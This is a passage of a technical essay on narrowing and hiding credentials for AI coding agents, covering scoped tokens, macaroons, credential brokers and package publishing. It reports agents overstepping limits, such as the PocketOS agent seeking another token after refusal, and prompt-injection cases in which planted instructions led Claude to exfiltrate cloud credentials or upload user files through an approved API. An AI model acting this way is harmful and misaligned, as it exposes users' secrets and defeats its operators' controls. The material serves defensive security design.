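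Sharma and colleagues argue that PAuth's translation errors will nearly always lead to unnecessary questions, because a faulty rule would let a wrong call through only if it happened to match the call's account number and amount. This argument is convincing for a payment to a stranger's account, but much less so for a package release. The package name and version number follow directly from the misreading, so two models that misread the manager in the same way will agree on every detail of the call.

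They treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm. Shi and colleagues also list ambiguous requests among Progent's limits. Noyan labels each description with a single correct set of permissions. So none of these evaluations measures how often an agent and the system that limits it both misread the same ambiguous request.

A better classifier would not solve this for publishing and signing, because a wrong grant can do far more harm than a wrong refusal. If the classifier's confidence is an accurate probability, a cutoff of 0.8 makes sense when a wrong grant is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, because a 20% chance of the larger harm then equals an 80% chance of the smaller one. When the agent is wrongly refused permission to publish, the manager has to send a message and perhaps loses an hour. If a mistaken public release is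 1,000 times worse than that, the cutoff should be about 99.9%, and a test on 100 tasks cannot show that any classifier is that reliable.

The company should therefore not let a program infer publishing or signing rights. It should limit the rights the classifier can choose from, excluding the npm and PyPI tokens, the signing key and the cloud administrator key. Shajari (2026) includes a similar limit in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. In that design, new evidence can widen or narrow an agent's authority, but never beyond what the person or organisation in charge has declared. Shajari has tested it only in simulated trading.

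The job that prepares version 3.0 of the library gets a token issued for that job alone, which lets it change one branch of the library's repository and run the tests. If the agent misreads the manager's request and tries to publish, the attempt fails. When the manager wants version 3.0 published, she starts a separate release job with a hand-written policy, and a person approves the result before it takes effect.

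### Over-grants and under-grants

People complain when an agent has too few rights but, as Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for permission lists implies, seldom notice when it has too many. A company that adjusts rights in response to complaints will therefore keep widening them and almost never narrow them. If the invented company's agent received 20 tasks a day and Noyan's 21% applied, about four a day would stop because the agent lacked a right. After a week, somebody would probably restore the old account.

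Approval prompts face the same pressure. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of them, depending on the user's habits. A simulated user who always chose "Always allow" answered a few prompts at the start and none afterwards, by which time the agent had standing access to everything it had requested.

Granting an agent rights that a task doesn't need is risky because the agent may use them even when it has another way to do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

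Noyan prefers granting too few rights to granting too many, because missing rights slow the work but give an attacker nothing to use. That holds only if the agent stops when it is refused. When the PocketOS agent's credentials did not work, it looked for another token. Progent's default refusal message tells the agent to continue with other tools or arguments. This is useful when the agent has picked a needlessly powerful tool, but risky on a machine with spare credentials. After a refused publication, the message should tell the agent to stop and report to the person who set the task. The agent may ignore that message as well, so the spare credentials have to be removed first.

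The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when the work needs them. To maintain least privilege, the company should let each extra right expire with the task and record both refusals and unused rights. The record of unused rights shows where an agent was given too much access, a problem that doesn't prompt complaints. If people keep approving the same right for the same kind of job, such as reading a second repository during every release preparation, it belongs in that job's written policy.

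The preparation job should not include publishing or signing rights, however often the agent asks for them. If the agent tries to publish ten times in a month of preparation work, the company should find out what in its own requests or bug reports keeps prompting the attempts.

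## Issuing the agent its own narrow, short-lived identity

Deciding which rights a job needs has no effect until the agent holds a credential with only those rights. The invented company's agent still works through its developer's account. To change that, the company has to give the agent its own identity and set up an issuer, a service that creates a new credential for each job.

### Problems with a borrowed login

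A person's login lets the agent do everything that person can do, and it is hard to take away from the agent alone. If a company revokes a developer's GitHub token to stop the agent, it also stops any of the developer's own scripts and build jobs that use the token.

The logs also can't show whether the agent or the developer published the mistaken release, because npm records the developer's account in both cases. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists shared logins among the old mistakes that companies are repeating with agents. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it.

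NIST adds that agents on people's own computers make this harder, because a company cannot easily keep a central register of them. The example company therefore moves its agent from the developer's laptop to a container, an isolated environment with its own account.

### How a credential reaches the agent

The preparation job for version 3.0 now starts like this:

1. The manager picks the "prepare a release" job, and the company's job scheduler starts the agent in a new container.
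2. The platform that runs the container vouches for it. It checks facts that the agent cannot change, such as which packaged software the container started from, and gives the host program a signed identity document.
3. The host program sends this document to the issuer, which verifies the signature, gets the name of the job from the scheduler and looks up the written policy for that job.
4. The issuer returns a credential with those rights and an expiry time.

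For the second step, the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE, the software that implements it. Package registries accept a similar exchange from build jobs, and some signing services use one to issue certificates that last only minutes.

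The scheduler has to supply the job's name, because otherwise an agent that had misread the manager could ask for a release job's credentials. The platform certifies only which program is running, not what the model has read, so an agent that has just read the planted comment in the bug report gets the same identity document as before.

### GitHub App tokens

A company can register a GitHub App, which is an identity for a program, and install it on chosen repositories. The issuer holds the App's private key and uses it to request an installation token:

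```
POST /app/installations/48210/access_tokens

{
  "repositories": ["library"],
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write",
    "actions": "read"
  }
}
```

GitHub returns a token that expires after one hour and covers one of the 40 repositories. The agent can use it to change files, propose merging the changes and read the test results. The issuer can request fewer rights than the App has, but never more. GitHub records the agent's pushes under the App's name, and the company can suspend the App without affecting the developer.

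A developer's classic personal access token with the `repo` scope works on every repository the developer can use, and it may have no expiry date. GitHub's newer fine-grained personal tokens can be limited to selected repositories and permissions, but GitHub still attributes requests made with them to the developer.

The installation token above still allows more than the job needs. Permission to write contents covers every branch, tag and release, so an agent that misunderstood the manager could merge the development branch and mark the result as version 3.0.0. To prevent this, the company has to add repository rules that stop the App from changing the main branch or creating version tags. The token request leaves out the `workflows` permission, so the agent can't change the files that define build jobs, but it can change scripts that those jobs run.

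### AWS session policies

The preparation job needs no cloud rights. Suppose, however, that the agent later has to find out why some customers' updates fail, which means reading the update server's logs. Amazon's cloud, AWS, lets the issuer start a temporary session in a role and attach a session policy that narrows it:

```
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-support \
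  --role-session-name update-failures \
  --duration-seconds 900 \
  --policy '{"Version": "2012-10-17", "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::update-logs/2026-11/*"}]}'
```

A session can make only the requests that both its role and its session policy allow. For example, if the role can read all logs and crash reports but the session policy allows reading only November's logs, the session can read only those logs. Adding permission to delete logs to the session policy would have no effect, because the role doesn't have that permission.

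The one exception is a policy on the storage itself, which can grant rights directly to a named session. AWS adds those rights without applying the session policy. The session policy is optional, and a session without one gets everything the role allows. The issuer should therefore start the session, because an agent that could start its own could leave the policy out.

### Recording both the user and the agent

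GitHub Apps and AWS roles identify the agent, but a service may also need to know whom the agent is working for. OAuth token exchange covers this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, released it as RFC 8693 in 2020. The host program sends the issuer two tokens, one for the user and one for the agent, and asks for a third:

```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
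&subject_token=MANAGER_TOKEN
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=AGENT_TOKEN
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&audience=issue-tracker
&scope=issues:read
```

The new token can contain fields like these:

```
{
  "sub": "manager",
  "act": { "sub": "release-agent" },
  "aud": "issue-tracker",
  "scope": "issues:read"
}
```

The issue tracker can now log that the release agent read the bug reports on the manager's behalf. However, *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that token exchange can represent impersonation as well as delegation. With impersonation, the token names only the manager, so the logs don't show that the agent was involved, just as with a borrowed login. To prevent this, the company has to configure its issuer to require the agent's token.

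If the agent hands work to another agent, the `act` field can contain another `act` field, and so on down the chain. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording this chain doesn't narrow the token's scope. The issuer may reduce the scope at each exchange, but the standard doesn't require this. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), a proposed addition to OAuth, explains that a service reading the chain also has to trust the issuer of the current token to have copied the earlier names accurately.

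### Tying a token to its holder

The tokens described so far work for anyone who copies them, but a sender-constrained token works only for a caller that can prove it holds a particular private key. Under RFC 9449, known as DPoP, the host program creates a key pair, and the issuer writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the program signs a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks that the signature matches the public key identified in the token.

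Mutual TLS gets the same result through the encrypted connection. When the program connects, it proves that it holds the private key for its certificate, and the service checks that certificate against a fingerprint in the token.

With either method, someone who finds a token in a log, a crash report or a Git commit cannot use it. The GitHub token that Palo Alto Networks found in a Microsoft project's build output would have been useless on its own if GitHub had required such a proof.

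They do not stop a thief who can also use the private key, so it matters where the company keeps that key. They don't stop the agent's own mistakes either, since the host program signs a wrong request like any other. DPoP's signed statement also doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the file in an upload.

### Macaroons and sub-agents

An agent that hands part of its work to a sub-agent should hand over only part of its rights. The agent can ask the issuer for a new token each time, but *Overlaying Governance* (2026) observes that OAuth was never designed for agents that delegate to other agents. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues described an alternative in *Macaroons* (2014). Anyone who holds a macaroon, a kind of token, can add restrictions to it without contacting the issuer, but nobody can remove them. Deriving a weaker credential from an existing one in this way is called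 attenuation.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. The issuing service computes the first signature from its own secret key k and the token's identifier:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

Each restriction cᵢ then produces a new signature, with the previous one as the key:

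sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The holder passes on only the identifier, the list of restrictions and the last signature. Suppose the invented company's build service accepts macaroons, and the agent preparing version 3.0 wants a sub-agent to run the Windows tests.

| Signature | Who adds the restriction | Restriction | What the token still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Nobody | None | Any build job for the library |
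| s₁ | Issuer | Branch is `prepare-3.0` | Any build job on that branch |
| s₂ | Issuer | Time is before 10:30 | The same, until 10:30 |
| s₃ | Main agent | Job is "test" | Tests on that branch, until 10:30 |
| s₄ | Main agent | System is Windows | Windows tests on that branch, until 10:30 |

The sub-agent receives s₄. When it asks for a test, the build service recomputes the whole chain from k and checks that the result is s₄ and that the request meets all four restrictions. If the sub-agent deletes the last restriction, it needs s₃ as the matching signature, which it can't compute from s₄. If it adds "job is deploy", the token stops working, because no request can be both a test and a deployment.

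The main agent still has the token with s₂, which allows any build job on the branch. If both agents run in one container and the sub-agent can read the main agent's memory or files, it can take that token. The main agent also chooses the restrictions, and may add none if it is confused or misled. The sub-agent then gets all of the main agent's access, but never more. Macaroons are usually bearer tokens, so anyone who steals a copy can use it until it expires.

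Cancelling rights gets complicated when several agents share a sub-agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that tracks who delegated what to whom. When someone cancels one delegation, the shared sub-agent keeps its access if another independent chain of authorization still supports it.

A permitted call can also return a new resource, such as an account with its own rights. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* argues that the agent's use of that resource must be authorized separately, because the original grant did not cover it.

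### *Delegation Without Trust*

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined how well existing tools meet these needs when agents delegate to one another. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the rights explicitly delegated to it. From this they derive eight requirements, and they check nine standards and token formats against them. The table lists those that, in their judgment, can fully meet each requirement. OpenID Connect is a login system built on OAuth, and Biscuit is a token format that, like macaroons, lets holders add restrictions.

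| Requirement | Can meet it in full |
|---|---|
| Every right traces back to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Each delegation can only narrow rights | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A stolen token fails away from its holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials expire quickly | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, Model Context Protocol |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | SPIFFE |
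| Cancellation promptly reaches every point that checks rights | None |
| A complete record reveals tampering | None |
| Software outside the model makes each decision | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

They then built a simple agent system that passes one broad token to every sub-agent and leaves each decision to the model. All four of their attacks succeeded: misusing a legitimate right, replaying a stolen token, acquiring extra rights and taking over a sub-agent. Their success is unsurprising, because the system was designed without any of the eight protections.

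Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph, a framework for building agents, with a scripted agent in place of a model. They also inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the Model Context Protocol's specification. By default, none of the three frameworks met any of the requirements, though none is presented as an authorization system. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* independently reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. The Model Context Protocol met one requirement fully and others partly, but Dantuluri and Sundi's tables are inconsistent about whether it partly covers key changes, cancellation and records.

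Their remedy is an authorization broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. It issues narrower tokens at each delegation and checks every call. The broker blocked all four attacks and 11 more that targeted its design, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it held the broad token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

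The average of 1.5 is the size of the sub-tasks that the simulation delegated, so it confirms that the broker enforces its tokens but not that real sub-tasks would be that small. The first attack is also a confused-deputy attack, which the broker can block only when the misuse falls outside the sub-task. If a planted comment led a release agent to publish too early, the broker would allow the call because the agent has the right to publish.

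In another test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. None of these tests used a live model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code for others to check.

### What a 90-day, a one-hour and a five-minute token leave open

Suppose a job takes 12 minutes, and a leak is equally likely at any moment of a token's life. If a thief tries to use the token a time d after the leak, and the token's lifetime is L, the chance that it still works is 1 − d/L, or zero when d is longer than L. The last column shows how many nine-second deletions like the one at PocketOS would fit back to back in the token's life.

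| Lifetime | Left over after the job | Works 10 minutes after a leak | Works a day after a leak | Nine-second deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 89 days, 23 hours, 48 minutes | 99.99% | 98.9% | 864,000 |
| One hour | 48 minutes | 83% | 0% | 400 |
| Five minutes, renewed twice | 3 minutes | 0% | 0% | 33 |

Most of the benefit comes from cutting token lifetimes to one hour, because old tokens left in files and Git history then no longer work. A one-hour token would probably have expired before the PocketOS agent found it.

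A short-lived token does not prevent mistaken calls while it is valid. In the hypothetical release, the agent could publish to npm in the first minute of a five-minute token, and the published package would stay public long after the token expired.

Renewal can also undo the benefit of short-lived tokens. OAuth issuers may supply a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens. If the agent holds a refresh token that lasts 90 days, someone who steals it can keep getting five-minute access tokens for the rest of that time. The issuer should instead check before each renewal that the job is still running.

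Very short lifetimes aren't always available. The shortest AWS session of this kind lasts 15 minutes, and a GitHub installation token lasts an hour unless the issuer revokes it sooner. Short lifetimes also make every job depend on the issuer, so an outage there stops the agent as soon as its current token expires.

Circumstances can also change while a token is valid, for example if the manager cancels the job after three minutes. Shajari proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority and marking every approved action with the current number. The component that carries out the action first checks whether the number has changed. If it has, the component refuses the action, and a queued action needs new approval even though nobody has revoked the original credential.

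### Standards in late 2026

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* rules, published on July 28, 2026, require a client to name the server it wants a token for. The server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass tokens on to other services. This prevents one tool's server from using an agent's token to act elsewhere.

These rules are optional and cover only connections over HTTP. Under the specification, a tool that runs as a local program and exchanges text directly with the agent should take its credentials from its environment instead. An agent on a developer's laptop may therefore get no protection from the new rules. Authentication over HTTP is also often weak. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live servers, in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth servers tested in the survey had at least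 one authentication flaw.

The rules for requesting extra rights also let rights accumulate during a long session, unless the client starts again. When a server refuses a call because the token's scope is too narrow, a client working for a user should ask for a new token with the missing scope added to all those it requested before. *Overlaying Governance* notes that OAuth 2.1 handles delegation and scope the same way as its predecessor.

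The IETF has several drafts on agent identity, but none is a finished standard. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lists three. A working group has adopted the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (version 04), which would let a company's login system vouch for a user to another service so that an agent could get a token there. AAuth (version 11) and PTV (version 01), a protocol for platform-attested agent identities, are still individual proposals. NIST's August post also mentions Transaction Tokens, which would carry details of the original authorization along a chain of agents and help narrow rights at each step.

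NIST's project began with the February 2026 concept paper, in which Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and whether its identity should be fixed or last only for a task. They proposed automated software development and deployment as one possible case study, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

NIST (2026) announced on September 15 that it had finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens. On October 27 it published Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also separate what an agent is allowed to do from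 what it decides to try.

NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, but the project's page at its cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies have had to use for AI since a September 2026 executive order.

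## Keeping keys and tokens out of the agent's environment

A token that the agent's commands can read, even one that lasts only an hour, can accidentally end up in logs and files. A credential broker is a trusted service that avoids this by holding the secret and adding it to permitted requests, so the agent never sees it.

### How a secret spreads

Suppose the example company leaves the npm token in the container while the agent prepares version 3.0. An installation fails, and the agent prints all the environment variables to diagnose it. The token is now part of the text the model reads, which the host program resends to the model's provider at each later step and saves in the session log. The agent may also paste the token into a test script and commit it. If the script fails, the error message may contain the whole request, including the token, and the build system stores that message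 in its own log. An agent with memory across sessions may also save the token for the next release.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides the exposure and misuse of a secret into five stages. Someone puts a secret where the agent can read it, and ordinary software copies it into histories, logs and memory. Then a planted instruction or a mistake leads to its disclosure or misuse. How much harm follows depends on what the token allows, and a thief can keep using a long-lived token elsewhere. A broker removes the first two stages, because the agent's environment contains no secret to copy, but it does not change what the token allows.

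A prompt that looks routine can be enough to make an agent leak credentials. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague by email into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary set-up work. The prompt included instructions to read the file with the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 tries, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's safeguards had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have helped.

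Blocking unknown addresses is not enough to prevent leaks. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) points out that an agent tricked by planted text can also leak a secret through a site it needs for its work, by hiding it in a public issue, pull request or comment.

### A request through a broker

The agent preparing version 3.0 wants to open a pull request, which proposes its changes for merging. With a broker, this takes seven steps:

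1. The agent's command names the service and the action, but contains no usable token. Some brokers give the command a placeholder to send instead, because many tools refuse to start without a token.
2. The container's network lets the request reach only the broker.
3. The broker identifies the job and looks up its written policy, as the issuer does when it creates a token.
4. The broker compares the host, method and path with the policy. The method is the part of a web request that distinguishes reading from writing, and the path is the part of the address after the host.
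5. If the policy allows the request, the broker removes any credential that the agent supplied, adds the real one and sends the request to GitHub.
6. GitHub replies. The broker strips cookies, authorization headers and anything that looks like a secret, and returns the rest. If the reply redirects to another host, the broker checks the new address before sending anything there.
7. The broker logs the job, the request and its decision, but not the secret.

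The policy for the preparation job could contain these rules, with everything else refused:

| Host | Method | Path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| api.github.com | GET | /repos/example/library/actions/runs | Allow and add the GitHub token |
| api.github.com | POST | /repos/example/library/pulls | Allow and add the GitHub token |
| registry.npmjs.org | GET | Any | Allow without a credential |

The agent can read test results, propose changes and install public packages. The broker refuses requests to create a GitHub release, because that is a POST to a different path, and requests to publish to npm, because that is a PUT.

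Some services put the important details in the body of the request, so the broker has to read the body too. A git push uses the same address for every branch of a repository. Interfaces built on GraphQL, a query language, usually accept every operation as a POST to one address. Railway's API works this way, so a rule based on host, method and path could not have distinguished the PocketOS deletion from a harmless query about the same account.

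An outside report to Anthropic showed why step 5 removes the agent's own credentials. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could connect only to approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own API. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API's address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by making the proxy pass only requests that carry the session's own token.

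Filtering credentials out of replies is the least reliable step. If the agent is allowed to create a new cloud key, the provider's reply contains that key. *Credential & token boundaries*, a guide to this design, warns that filters miss unfamiliar formats and sometimes remove harmless text. Refusing requests that create credentials is safer than relying on the filter.

### Designs in current coding tools

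Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the git proxy that Claude Code uses in its cloud sessions. Inside the session, git holds only a limited credential for the proxy. The proxy verifies this credential, checks details such as the branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token. The real git credentials and signing keys stay outside the session, so code that takes over the session cannot copy them.

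According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the agent can push only to the session's current branch, and its API requests can reach only the repositories attached to the session. But the proxy can also authenticate `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, with the user's real credentials, and Anthropic mentions `gh release` as a reason developers might install it. The limit on pushes does not cover that command, so an agent that misunderstood the manager might be able to create the 3.0.0 release on GitHub without pushing to the main branch.

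The git proxy protects only GitHub credentials. Anthropic's cloud environments have no dedicated store for other secrets. Any command can read the environment variables a user sets, so Anthropic tells users not to put API keys in them.

A more general design is an outgoing proxy that adds credentials to web requests for many services. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that runs on the host machine, outside the sandbox. The user stores the secret on the host, and a configuration file specifies which requests belong to a service and which header the service expects. The agent sees only a placeholder, except that one setting for OAuth logins sends the real token into the sandbox.

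Claude Code offers something similar on a developer's own computer, but as of October 2026 its sandbox is off by default. Turning it on restricts where shell commands can write, but they can still read almost the whole computer, including credential files. To protect secrets, the developer has to list each one and choose whether to block or mask it. When a secret is masked, commands see a placeholder, and a proxy replaces it with the real value on requests to chosen hosts. Claude Code accepts masking rules only from the user, the administrator or the command that starts it. If a repository could set these rules, its author could have the real secret sent to any host they chose.

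Masking also has practical gaps:

- The proxy must decrypt each request to insert the secret, which depends on an experimental setting. Without it, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails.
- On macOS, commands cannot read a masked file at all, so tools that need the file stop working in the sandbox.
- If the developer masks only part of a file and the search pattern matches nothing, commands on Linux can by default read the real file.
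- The sandbox covers shell commands only. Claude's file-reading tool and local tool servers run outside it, and Claude may ask to repeat a failed command outside it unless someone has turned that option off.

According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex makes secrets available to the scripts that prepare the container, then removes them before the agent starts work. Ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task. Removing secrets early suits a token that is needed only during set-up, for example to download private packages. It cannot help with a service the agent has to use later, and a set-up script that writes the token to a configuration file could leave a copy behind.

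OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, written for developers who build agents on its API, recommends a broker for services that an agent uses while it works. OpenAI warns that putting a secret from a secure store into the agent's environment still exposes it. One key remains readable in the sandbox, but it can only connect the environment to OpenAI's service.

GitHub's agentic workflows, which run agents as build jobs, go furthest in separating the agent from its writes. The agent's job can read the repository but cannot change it. A workflow for the preparation job could include these settings:

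```
permissions:
  contents: read
  actions: read
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
```

When the agent tries to open a pull request, a separate component saves the proposal to a file. After the agent has finished, ordinary software checks the file against the workflow's rules, which can limit the number of pull requests and remove links and secrets. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes another job, in which a second model looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds neither, a third job opens the pull request with a token for that purpose.

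An agent that misunderstood the manager could ask for a release here, but with these settings no job would carry it out. The protection depends on the settings, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that a workflow can also publish content or merge pull requests automatically. The separation also means that the agent has stopped by the time the write happens, so it cannot correct a write that fails.

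Other GitHub products follow different rules. Companies can set environment variables for Copilot cloud agent, and the scripts and tools that Copilot runs can read them. A company that uses several agents therefore has to check each one, even when they come from the same supplier.

### The Corvic experiments

Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes the product they tested, Corvic Security Vault. Code that an agent runs on Corvic's platform gets a list of connectors, each for one outside service. The code names a connector, and the vault adds the credential to requests sent to that service's address.

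The researchers ran two experiments on September 27, 2026, one with a connector for FRED, an online source of economic data, and the other with a connector for GitHub. The experiments included 16 security checks in total, and the researchers set the expected result of each in advance.

As a positive control, the code sent GitHub a request to identify the account in use. GitHub returned an authenticated identity although the code held no token, so the vault must have supplied one. The negative controls tested whether the credential went anywhere else. The code sent requests to websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. OpenAI's API, which was unrelated to either connector, returned a missing-authentication error. Without the positive control, the negative controls could have passed simply because the sandbox had no network connection or no credential.

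Kenney and colleagues also looked for secrets inside the sandbox. They found none in its 20 environment variables or the headers the code had prepared, and none of the 12 common credential files they checked for existed. Requests to Amazon's and Google's metadata services timed out. All 16 checks had the expected result.

The FRED connector failed because the vault put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address. FRED rejected the request with a missing-key error. Nothing leaked, but the connector could not be used until someone corrected its settings. The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as evidence, because no successful request showed that the vault was supplying a usable key. Only that experiment included the searches for credential files and the metadata requests.

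The results are believable for the paths that the researchers checked, but sixteen checks by the product's maker are weak evidence of how often such a system fails. Kenney and colleagues do not present the study as a certification. They did not test redirects, OAuth token renewal or an attacker who controls a connected service. They also did not run a set of prompt-injection attacks against an agent using the vault, which they call the most valuable next step.

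### Hiding a secret does not narrow it

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding the vault. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, using their own judgment rather than measurements, and multiplied the two.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Planted instructions mislead the agent | 25 | 12 |
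| A credential reaches the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| The agent finds a credential in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| A connector has too many rights | 20 | 15 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or errors reveal a secret | 16 | 8 |
| Someone configures a connector wrongly | 9 | 6 |

The score for a connector with too many rights fell by only a quarter, the smallest proportional drop in the table. A token that can delete a database can still do so when a broker attaches it. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a broker, the agent would not have found it in an unrelated file. But if the agent had done its normal work through that broker with the same account-wide token, the broker would have attached the token to the deletion request too.

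One of Anthropic's examples of masking shows the same problem with publishing. It masks an npm token without naming a host, so the proxy inserts the real token into requests to every host the sandbox may reach. The agent usually has to reach npm's registry to install packages. If the sandbox allows this and the token can publish, the agent can publish a package without ever seeing the token.

A broker may also accept requests from programs other than the agent. GitHub's workflows use a proxy that adds the model provider's credential to requests, and GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to distinguish between callers inside the agent's container. A malicious package that the agent installs for a test could send requests through such a proxy.

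The company therefore has to narrow the credential as well as hide it. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) describes a gateway that finds the rights the user and the agent share, then issues a short-lived credential limited to those rights. In one example, the user can read personnel files and the agent can read finance and engineering files. They share no rights, so the gateway issues no credential.

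Red Hat's gateway gives the agent a temporary credential, so it limits the damage from a leak but doesn't hide the credential from the agent. Red Hat prefers services that enforce the limits themselves, as AWS does with session policies, because AWS checks every request even if the gateway later fails. This only helps if the gateway wrote the right policy. For services without such limits, including Slack, Red Hat proposes a proxy that filters each call.

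### One place that holds every key

A broker also puts many credentials in one place. Red Hat's gateway is the only component with the master credentials, such as GitHub App keys and the main database passwords. Someone who takes over the gateway could use all of them, and an outage could stop every agent that depends on it.

Attackers have reason to look for such places. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorized access to secrets users had stored for their applications, and advised affected users to replace those secrets. Kenney and colleagues note that the disclosure doesn't prove the intruders stole every secret. Attackers have also compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that many companies use to reach several model providers.

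A broker is often new software. Anthropic reports that the established isolation tools in its products held up, but the proxy it wrote itself failed in the Cowork incident. A company should keep its broker small and use existing components where it can.

Central storage is still usually better than leaving copies on every developer's laptop, because the company has one service to watch and one place to replace keys. The company can also limit the damage from a compromised broker by running separate brokers for different jobs. If the broker for preparation jobs holds only a key for a GitHub App restricted to the library's repository, an attacker who takes over that broker cannot publish to npm.

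### The seven credentials behind a broker

A web proxy can hold most of the example company's credentials, but not all. AWS requests carry signatures computed with the secret key, so the proxy has to sign each request again. Most database programs do not use web requests, so a web proxy cannot supply their credentials. A code-signing key has to stay in a signing service or hardware device that never releases it.

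| Credential | How to keep it out of the container | What the agent could still do with permission to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrator key | Proxy that signs AWS requests | Delete the production database and its backups |
| npm token | Proxy that adds a header | Publish a version the company may be unable to withdraw |
| PyPI token | Proxy that adds a header | Publish a version that others install |
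| Code-signing key | Separate signing service | Get a genuine signature on the wrong file |
| Production database password | Database proxy or separate job | Read, change or delete customer data |
| GitHub token | Proxy for git and API requests | Change code in any repository the proxy allows |
| Apple notarization credential | Separate job that submits files | Submit the wrong application for scanning |

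For the preparation job, the company connects only GitHub. The agent cannot use the other six credentials from its own container, because it cannot read them and the broker refuses requests that need them. The agent can use the GitHub token on one branch of one repository but cannot copy it. It can still edit scripts that build jobs run, so the company must also keep secrets out of any job that runs unreviewed code from that branch.

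A release job needs the npm and PyPI tokens, the signing key and the Apple credential. Putting them behind a broker prevents theft, but an agent that runs the job on the wrong branch can still sign and publish that branch.

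## Limiting the right to publish packages

npm and PyPI now let a company do without the publishing tokens that a broker would otherwise hold. Under trusted publishing, the registry accepts a package from one named build workflow, so the company has to control who can start that workflow.

### How a mistaken release spreads

Publishing rights cover more than uploading new versions. According to PyPI's *Common questions*, a project's maintainers can upload releases and its owners can also delete them. On npm, a token with write access can also mark versions as deprecated and move distribution tags, labels that each point to one version. People who install a package without choosing a version get the one labelled `latest`. npm gives each new release that label unless the publisher picks another, so version 3.0.0 in the invented release becomes the default download almost at once.

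Many projects accept any new version within a stated range and install it at their next build. npm projects usually accept only updates with the same first number. If a package is at version 2, a release published by mistake as 2.9.1 would therefore reach more npm projects than one published as 3.0.0. Python projects often state only a minimum version, and those would install 3.0.0 at their next build too.

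Packages can include scripts that run during installation, before anyone uses the software. GitHub, which owns npm, turned these scripts off by default in npm 12, but older versions still run them. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days before proposing an ordinary new version, which gives people some time to notice a bad one.

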